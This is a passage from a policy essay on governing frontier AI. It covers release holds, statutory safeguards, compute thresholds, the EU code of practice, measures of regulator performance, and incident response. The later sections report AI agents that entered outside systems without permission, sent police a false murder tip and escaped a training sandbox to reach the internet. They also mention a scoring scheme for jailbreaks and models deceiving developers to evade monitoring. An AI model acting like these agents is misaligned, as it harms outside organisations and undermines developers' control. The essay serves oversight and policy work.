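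The framework partly works against this by encouraging companies to submit models that are as close to launch as possible. It is useful for testers to see nearly the same product as the public will, but any problem they find then delays the release when delay is most expensive. A short early review followed by a check of the final version would probably be cheaper.

A government should replace the developer's $200 million loss with the country's loss, which may be very different. The country loses little if customers switch from the delayed American model to another American one, but more if they switch to a Chinese model and stay with it. If each week of delay added $100 million in lasting losses to foreign rivals, the break-even chance would rise from 3.2% to 4.8%.

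A hold can also alarm customers who never used the model. Dean Ball told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that abruptly removing America's best models from foreign use had made the strategy behind the administration's own AI export programme irrelevant. A foreign hospital choosing an AI supplier might reasonably worry that the US government could cut off its access without warning.

Other omissions favour caution. The calculation counts deaths, and even the ruin of a country, only as financial losses. It also ignores that officials can lift a mistaken hold soon after imposing it, but nobody can recall a pathogen or published model weights. Irreversible harm therefore justifies a hold at a lower probability than the table gives. But a hold also keeps the model from defenders, and attackers may find security holes first in the meantime.

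The chance of disaster is the number officials know least about, especially for an emerging risk. The calculation still helps, because they only have to judge whether the chance is above or below the break-even point. But if experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation won't settle whether a four-week hold is justified, and officials would do better to order a one-week hold and use it to find out more.

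### The parts of a well-made power

The Atlantic Council wants the power to rest on published criteria and a written finding, which Congress would receive within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. The Center for American Progress also proposes court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The table combines these proposals and adds a few others.

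| Part | What a law could provide | What happened to Fable in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Statutory trigger** | Congress lists the kinds of dangerous ability and severity that allow a hold | Commerce used export controls, with no published criteria for AI models |
| **Evidence standard** | Testers write a technical finding | Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
| **Time limit** | The hold ends after 30 days | Officials published no end date |
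| **Disclosure** | The company gets the reasons at once, Congress within 48 hours, and the public a summary | The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details |
| **Court review** | A judge can quickly narrow or end the hold | The company negotiated in private |
| **Renewal by someone else** | A court or independent panel decides on any extension | Commerce decided when to start and when to stop |
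| **Known route to approval** | The developer knows which tests to pass and when it will get an answer | The terms appeared only in a private settlement |

The evidence standard is the hardest part to get right. The Atlantic Council would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend a model already in wide use. That would protect companies well, but it would make the government wait until people were getting hurt, which is too late if the risk is a biological weapon.

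A better rule would require more evidence for longer holds. Officials might order a seven-day hold if they had reasonable grounds to fear severe harm, and a 30-day hold only with a written finding from the testers. A longer hold would need a judge's approval. This fits the illustration, in which a one-week hold is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is at least 0.8%, and a twelve-week hold only if it is at least 9.6%. The rule could also cover some dangers that nobody has listed, provided that the trigger includes severe harm in general as well as named risks such as cyberattacks.

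A written finding needs an agreed way to describe a danger. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Companies shouldn't decide which scores justify a shutdown, but a government could adopt the criteria and set the thresholds itself.

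The Atlantic Council would have CAISI make the finding and Commerce's export control bureau enforce it, so that no agency could do both. Developers might then show CAISI less than they do now. Because of that risk, the Council would base the thresholds for review on factors other than what companies volunteer. That risk is also another reason to give CAISI a legal right of access.

Disclosure matters even when the government turns out to be right. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. CAISI was under orders not to publish its assessments, so the public had only the company's account of what a government laboratory had found.

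The law also has to specify what happens if the testing centre doesn't decide by the deadline. Automatic approval would prevent slow testers from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed centre might let a dangerous one through. With automatic refusal, staff shortages would block releases. Approval seems the better default for a model that the developer can still withdraw. Open weights can't be withdrawn once released, so the law could allow one short extension for them.

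### Limits under the US Constitution

A law with all these parts would still have to survive a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking speech or publication beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards. So the law's chances depend heavily on whether an AI model counts as speech.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The closest precedent is an export-control case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed with him that the program was speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal ruling as not covering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question is still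 open.

Legal writers have since disagreed about whether the First Amendment protects AI models and their outputs. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that a model's output isn't its maker's or user's speech, because the model can produce ideas that neither has thought of or endorsed. Rules on tools that people use to speak would still get some scrutiny. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on dangerous models targets what the weights do, not what they express. Another Lawfare article argues that language models come close to pure speech and deserve the strictest protection.

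A legislature can act before it is settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) offers a model for those protections. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films and held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and carry the burden of proof there. The same rules for AI would hardly hinder a government that has good evidence.

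Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system for models if it has safeguards of this kind. They are more doubtful about a law letting the government classify AI research. To defend such a law, officials might have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

The power also has to come from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic and political importance, and control over the release of frontier models surely qualifies. An executive order can't substitute for that authorization. But ordinary rulemaking can take years, and Mark and Scher worry that it will be too slow for AI. Congress could write the safeguards into the statute and let the agency revise the technical thresholds under a faster procedure.

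The constitutional right to due process adds a smaller requirement. The government must generally give people notice and a chance to respond before taking away something they have a legal claim to, so Mark and Scher want the law to specify when a developer acquires such a claim to its model. One sensible date is the day officials approve the release, since until then the developer is still waiting for a decision. After approval, the government would have to give the developer a hearing before withdrawing the model or, in an emergency, within a few days afterwards.

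## Keeping the rules current and testing whether they work

Any law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and the definition goes out of date. Many laws use the amount of training computation, because a developer knows the figure in advance and officials can check it against the developer's chips. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

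### How a threshold ages

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and training a model that can help someone make a pathogen currently takes 10²⁶. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, it will drop below the threshold in 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). After that, a developer could train an equally dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

The newest published rate is slightly slower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a 2.5-fold fall each year, so a tenfold fall would take about 2.5 years. But half the weight in that average goes to the cost of running models, not training them. For training alone, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

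| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Illustration above | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), central estimate | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60-fold | 7 months |

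The MIRI figure measures how quickly developers can cheaply reproduce an existing model's abilities, which is close to what a regulator worried about copycats needs to know. MIRI is a research institute that favours strong limits on AI, and its weighting of the data is partly subjective.

The true rate for small developers could also be much lower than any of these. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large training runs far more than small ones. According to Tadepalli's account of this research, only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take about 26 years. However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and that the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³.

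Officials therefore can't set a threshold once and calculate when to replace it. They have to keep measuring, especially if AI is speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic. They also can't keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that rules based on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

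The European Union has the opposite problem. Its AI Act places extra duties on models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest models would use 125 times as much computation as a threshold set at the frontier three years earlier, so the threshold would cover many models that are no longer unusual. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite calls from experts and governments to do so.

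A threshold has to rise to keep up with the frontier but fall to keep catching a particular danger. A single number can't do both, which is another reason to combine a spending threshold with a separate trigger for dangerous abilities.

### Six ways to keep rules current

| Method | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad duty plus a code** | The law says "manage severe risks", and a code says how | Companies may refuse to sign a stricter code |
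| **Power to change thresholds** | Officials change a number without a new law | They may never use the power |
| **Expiry date** | The rule ends unless legislators renew it | A useful rule may lapse by accident |
| **Scheduled review** | Officials must reconsider the rule by a set date | The date slips, or the review changes nothing |
| **Measured trigger** | A duty starts when a test finds a certain ability | The test misses the ability, or nobody runs it |
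| **Supervised trial** | Some users get the product early, under close watch | The trial users aren't typical, or nobody follows up |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The procedure is fairly quick. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. But Article 51 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether a change is necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, yet the Commission still gave the figure as 10²⁵ in July.

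An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but they may miss the deadline. An American law protecting companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, during a largely unrelated budget dispute.

A measured trigger ties the rule to the danger itself. OpenAI suggests something similar in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which would require CAISI to test the most capable models and would set thresholds for when a new version needs another test. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin doubts that safety tests before release can work at all, because the risks are so broad and the technology changes so fast. This is a good reason not to rely on triggers alone, but a test for one severe danger can still be worth having even if it misses others.

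The closest precedent for supervised trials is in medicine. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes adaptive licensing, in which regulators approve a drug earlier but only for the patients most likely to benefit. They then follow those patients through registries and health records, and adjust the licence as evidence comes in. An AI regulator could let 50 hospitals use a new model for three months and require them to report every serious error. This wouldn't work for open weights, since anyone in the trial could copy them.

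### The European code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose models is the main test so far of combining a broad duty with a detailed code. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code explains how, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. They began in July 2024, held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants, and received over 1,600 written submissions.

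The European Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show compliance another way.

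*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also states an economic goal, opening with the objective of improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. The chapter may bring a diplomatic benefit too, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may shape what other countries expect of frontier developers.

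Different parts of the system have different review schedules. The EU AI Office must review the code at least every two years. Developers reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, and run lighter tests at set points in between, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. The Commission must review the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. A wider evaluation is due by August 2028 and every four years after that, under the European Commission's *Article 112*.

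| Time between reviews | Fall in computation needed, at 2.5-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (developers' frameworks) | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years (code) | 6-fold | 100-fold |
| 4 years (wider evaluation) | 40-fold | 10,000-fold |

The yearly reviews by developers therefore matter most, although these are also the reviews over which officials have the least control.

The code's main weakness is that updates depend on consent. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says signatories will be invited to sign any new version and may withdraw at any time. If the AI Office makes the code much stricter, companies may leave, and officials will have to judge the compliance of each company that does separately. The office has more bargaining power now that the Commission can fine companies that break the Act, whether or not they signed the code.

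### What planned adaptation requires

A promise to review a rule often achieves very little. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and gathered new evidence for the review. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, mostly in health, safety and the environment, five did both. Six of the others were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept them.

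In some other programmes, agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The road safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff didn't know of any case in which the agency had used one of the studies to change a rule.

The best of the five programmes covers air pollution. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to change the limit. The agency often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, the reviews changed many limits. The rules on airborne particles originally covered all visible soot. When studies showed that small particles did the most harm, the EPA shifted its limits to particles under 10 micrometres and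 later to those under 2.5.

The particle reviews went well partly because Congress funded ten years of research on the questions the next reviews would have to answer. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review encourages such research, because few people will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule.

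The survey is small, and the researchers call it preliminary, but it suggests that an AI law should specify who gathers the evidence, who pays for it and who can sue if a review is late. Each year, CAISI or a national academy could assess how much computation a dangerous ability requires, and the regulator would then have 60 days to change the threshold or publicly explain why not. The law probably has to require this, because none of the agencies surveyed had eagerly sought such reviews.

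### The dangers of changing the rules

Frequent updates might only loosen the rules, because each review gives companies another chance to lobby. A company with a billion dollars at stake will send more lawyers than groups representing the public will. McCray and colleagues suspect that public-interest groups avoid repeated reviews for this reason.

The digital omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to the AI Act, loosened the Act by delaying its rules for high-risk AI. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the package also gave the AI Office stronger powers, including inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a violation continues. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes a more careful way to loosen rules than delaying them. The Commission may limit some duties for AI in products such as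 medical devices, but only where other EU laws protect people at least as well.

The EPA's reviews tightened some limits and relaxed others, so regular review doesn't have to favour industry. A sensible safeguard is to require the same written evidence for loosening a rule as for tightening it.

Rules that change often can also deter investment. A developer may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run a year before release, and it will hesitate if its legal duties could change halfway through. McCray and colleagues speculate that regulated firms prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. Governments can reduce the uncertainty by announcing changes early and applying them only to training runs that start later. The EU gave models already on sale in August 2025 two more years to comply. Such a delay is reasonable for paperwork requirements, but not for rules that address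 a newly discovered danger, which may be just as serious in an older model.

A fixed formula would be even more predictable, letting developers plan years ahead. If a law cut a 10²⁶ threshold by a factor of 2.5 every January, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two. But the published rates differ so much that the formula might be badly wrong, so an outside panel should be able to correct it.

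Finally, officials may change the rules out of public view. The White House did this with its testing framework, which it kept secret even after companies had started to follow it. The EU drafted its code far more openly, but the signatories now discuss how to apply it in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. If the taskforce settles what a vague duty means, it can change the rule without changing its text. The AI Office could make such changes visible by publishing each interpretation with its reasons. For urgent changes, a law could let officials act at once and consult the public afterwards, with the change expiring after 90 days unless they complete the consultation.

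### Two kinds of mistake

An institution with current rules can still apply them badly. It can block a safe product or approve a dangerous one, and the more visible mistake will get most of the attention.

With medicines, as with nuclear reactors, it is usually easier to see that a regulator has been too lenient than too strict. The patients harmed by a dangerous drug can be identified, and their doctors know what they took. If the regulator blocks a good drug, some patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

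For frontier AI, wrongly approving a model may often be harder to notice than wrongly blocking one. When the US government blocked Claude Fable 5, millions of people noticed, and a rich company had good reason to complain. If officials wrongly approve a model that helps criminals write better malware, the victims may never learn which model the criminals used, or that they used AI at all. Slow harms with many causes, such as air pollution or a gradual rise in fraud, are also hard to trace.

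An AI disaster with a clear cause would be as visible as a plane crash, but a small company that drops a useful product because the rules look too expensive won't make the news. An institution should therefore look for mistakes that nobody will report. It can retest a sample of approved models after six months, and check whether the models it held back turned out to be more dangerous than similar ones that other countries allowed.

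### What deadlines did to drug reviews

An obvious way to measure a regulator's performance is by how long its reviews take, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to meet targets for this. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines of six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for most others.

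Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
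| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

For example, if 2% of the other drugs had to leave the market, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had to leave too. The estimate is very imprecise, since the confidence interval would put that share anywhere from 2.6% to 36%.

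FDA staff challenged the data in the same journal that July, and the researchers published a correction with a new analysis. They stood by their conclusion, but the ratios in the table predate the correction and shouldn't be treated as settled. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published a longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

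The link is more likely to exist because some reviewers hurried than because the cases were hard. Hard cases take longer to review and could explain part of it, but the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer.

This doesn't prove that the deadlines did more harm than good. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost at most 56,000. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is 2.5 times the highest estimate of the loss, though these estimates include the effects of the fees and extra reviewers as well as the deadlines.

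OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the review deadline, so in the last few days testers would be under pressure to finish on time, whatever they had left to check. A single short extension, which makes sense for open-weight models, could relieve that pressure for other models too, if testers explained in writing what they still had to test. The institution should also record how close to the deadline it made each decision. If the models it passed on the last day later cause more trouble than those it passed earlier, the deadline is too short or the institution has too few staff.

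### Indicators for both goals

The EU's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out performance indicators, says not to expect any in the final version, and strengthens the reporting duties instead. This avoids numbers that would soon be out of date, but reports from companies don't show whether the regulator is doing a good job.

A government could start with seven indicators. Each needs a check, because people whose budgets depend on an indicator will find ways to improve the number without improving what it measures.

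| Indicator | Goal it mainly serves | How to game it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time from a new dangerous ability to a tested safeguard** | Containing risk | Record the ability late, or test the safeguard gently | Start the clock when anyone first demonstrates the ability, and let outsiders attack the safeguard |
| **Share of findings acted on** | Containing risk | Recommend only easy things, or count promises as action | Report severe findings separately, and verify the repairs |
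| **Serious incidents involving approved models** | Containing risk | Define "serious" narrowly, or discourage reports | Compare with hospitals', insurers' and police records |
| **Share of serious incidents of a kind the institution had warned about** | Containing emerging risks | Issue vague warnings about everything | Count only dated warnings that name a specific harm |
| **Length of reviews** | National advantage | Pause the clock to ask questions, or rush before the deadline | Count from first submission, and follow up late approvals |
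| **Holds on models no more dangerous than those already on sale** | National advantage | Demand a trivial change, then call the hold justified | Have outsiders test the model before and after the change |
| **Regular use of AI by small firms and public services** | National advantage | Count accounts that nobody uses | Survey what people actually do with it |

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, shows the value and limits of counting how many findings are acted on. McCray and colleagues cite a report that the authorities have carried out more than 80% of its well over 10,000 recommendations, which is impressive for a body that can't order anyone to act. But the figure doesn't show whether the rest included the most important ones.

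Averages can hide problems too. If nine reviews take 10 days each and the tenth takes 200, the average is 29 days, although no review took close to that long. The median is 10 days, which doesn't show that one company waited more than six months. An institution should publish both the median and the slowest cases.

The time from the first demonstration of a danger to a tested safeguard is the best single measure of how well an institution handles emerging risks, because it applies even to dangers nobody listed beforehand. Real cases may be rare, so officials could supplement them with results from incident exercises. Suppose a university shows on March 1 that a model can take over hospital networks, the institution confirms it on March 20, and a safeguard passes its test on April 30. The delay is 60 days, including 19 before officials confirmed the danger. More testers might shorten those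 19 days, but the other 41 depend mostly on the developer.

No institution should calculate its own score. A national audit office could collect the figures and send them directly to the legislature. It should also change some of the indicators every few years, after staff have learned how to game them, and keep a few fixed so that legislators can follow the trend.

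## Preparing for AI incidents and recovering from them

Up-to-date rules and careful tests won't stop every AI accident or attack, so a government also has to plan its response. The response has six stages, and each requires a power or an agreement that was in place before the incident began.

| Stage | Institution needed | Power or agreement it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticing** | Monitoring teams at AI developers, plus outside researchers | Duty to monitor models during training and tests, not only after release |
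| **Reporting** | One government office that reads reports day and night | Law with deadlines that also covers near misses |
| **Deciding who leads** | A named lead agency, advised by a testing centre such as CAISI | Emergency plan that ministers have already approved |
| **Limiting the spread** | Developers, a cybersecurity agency and an information-sharing centre | Power to order a temporary stop, and agreements to share warnings |
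| **Restoring service** | Operators of power grids, hospitals and payment systems | Duty to keep and rehearse a way of working without AI |
| **Learning** | Investigators independent of the developer and the regulator | Power to obtain records and question staff |

### Noticing an incident

In the second half of 2026, developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their AI agents had entered outside computer systems or contacted outside people without permission. Most happened while the companies were training or testing the agents. The dates in the table come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

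| Date | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies | September 18, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |
| June 18 | An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal | September 24, 98 days later |
| July | OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face | By July 21, about a week after Hugging Face detected it |
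| July 18 | An Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | October 9, 83 days later |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to the broadcaster KQED. A small charity or a town council probably would not have detected it.

Developers have had trouble finding incidents in their own records. Anthropic used an AI agent to search more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the search missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic's staff found in August while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. OpenAI has been searching about 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations, according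 to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

Incidents are also hard to count consistently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) classes an outage on July 19 as fitting the monitor's definition. Six days later, its entry *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) classes a similar outage as causing no harm that counts. A government that wants to know whether incidents are becoming more common will need a tighter definition.

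### Reporting it

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails that a minister released to parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had documented the incident internally by August 12 but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until September 10. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

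The email came 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident, and at least 29 more passed before the email. If the law had required a report within 15 days of discovery, the email would have arrived by August 27, two weeks earlier. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have arrived by August 15. Neither deadline would have shortened the time before discovery, so a reporting law also needs a duty to monitor.

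OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The need to check facts is a reason to mark a first report as provisional, but a poor reason to leave the owner of a vulnerable system uninformed for a month.

California already has a 15-day deadline, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but its law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers few incidents. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises it, developers must report three main kinds:

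- tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into a company and reads its files will usually fall outside all of these categories. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

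OpenAI now wants California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, likewise says the state still has to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

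The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice sets the deadlines: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category fits the 2026 break-ins much better than anything in SB 53. However, the Act governs models on the European market, and it's less clear what it requires when a model available only inside the company causes the incident. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the delayed rules for those systems apply.

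A better law would require developers to send a short first notice to both the government and the victim whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. This could produce a lot of reports. OpenAI alone has had to notify over a hundred organisations, and many of the events were closer to nuisances than to serious break-ins. A one-page form and a team to sort the reports would make most of that volume manageable. The office would also need the power to order a developer to preserve its logs, because otherwise the developer would decide which evidence to keep.

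### Deciding who leads

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The hurried White House taskforce and the meeting with bank chiefs came only afterwards. Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, but two weeks after the announcement, Axios reported that CISA still couldn't use the model. CAISI was reportedly testing it, the Treasury was negotiating for access, and the National Security Agency was using it, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

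CISA had full access by June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House cyber office hadn't set clear rules for using it. Defense One (2026) separately reported that the lack of guidance also frustrated technology chiefs at other agencies. CISA is the agency a power company would naturally call for advice, yet it got the model about two months late.

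Although there were good reasons to keep Mythos from most people, officials could have agreed months earlier which agencies would get such a model first and who would coordinate them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published five months before Mythos, recommended much of this. It called for contingency plans for AI risks, AI companies' help in updating CISA's response playbooks, regular exercises that include companies and nonprofits, and a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. Joint leadership is fine for planning, but in an emergency one agency should be in charge, for example CISA for a cyberattack and the health department for an outbreak.

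Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, proposes writing emergency powers in advance that take effect automatically when defined conditions are met. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to judicial and public scrutiny. AI safety institutes would act as the technical authority. The automatic trigger is useful because officials don't first have to persuade anyone that the emergency is real, but it will miss dangers its drafters didn't foresee. A minister should therefore also be able to activate the powers, subject to approval by a judge or the legislature within days.

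Local officials also need to know their powers. In his RAND paper on resilience, Jackson writes that firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building. Cutting off a data centre because an AI agent inside it seems to be disrupting the local grid is much harder to justify legally, and working out which machines to switch off may take too long.

### Limiting the spread

The first people able to stop a misbehaving agent usually work for its developer. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from an environment meant to have no connection. It did little with this access, sending at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. A staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox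 failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and abandoned the model concerned. It was the company's second pause in about a month. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That would have helped in September if the person who saw the alert was allowed to give the order.

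Both pauses were the company's own decision. A government that wanted to compel one would need power over training as well as releases, since the models involved weren't on sale. The government could use the same safeguards as for a short hold on a release.

Defenders can also limit the damage by repairing systems before attackers reach them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

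Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start was worth having. The model's contribution is less certain. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real improvement in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. If each of 10,000 flaws took two working days to fix, the repairs would occupy about 90 people for a year. Many of the flaws are in free software that volunteers maintain.

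Anthropic, a private company, also decided which organisations could defend themselves first. Its criteria were sensible, such as how many people an attack would affect, but it is not accountable to anyone if it leaves out a vital water company. Governments could keep a ranked list of organisations that should get early access to any model of this kind, and ask developers to follow it.

### Sharing warnings

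Organisations that aren't on the list can still benefit from being told what to repair. Companies in the United States have shared warnings about threats since the late 1990s through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, each of which serves one industry. The AI Action Plan proposes a centre of this kind, which the homeland security department and the national cyber director would help to run, according to IFP. If a bank discovered an AI system exploiting a flaw in its payment software, it would report the attack, and the centre would alert utilities, hospitals and other banks so that they could patch the same flaw.

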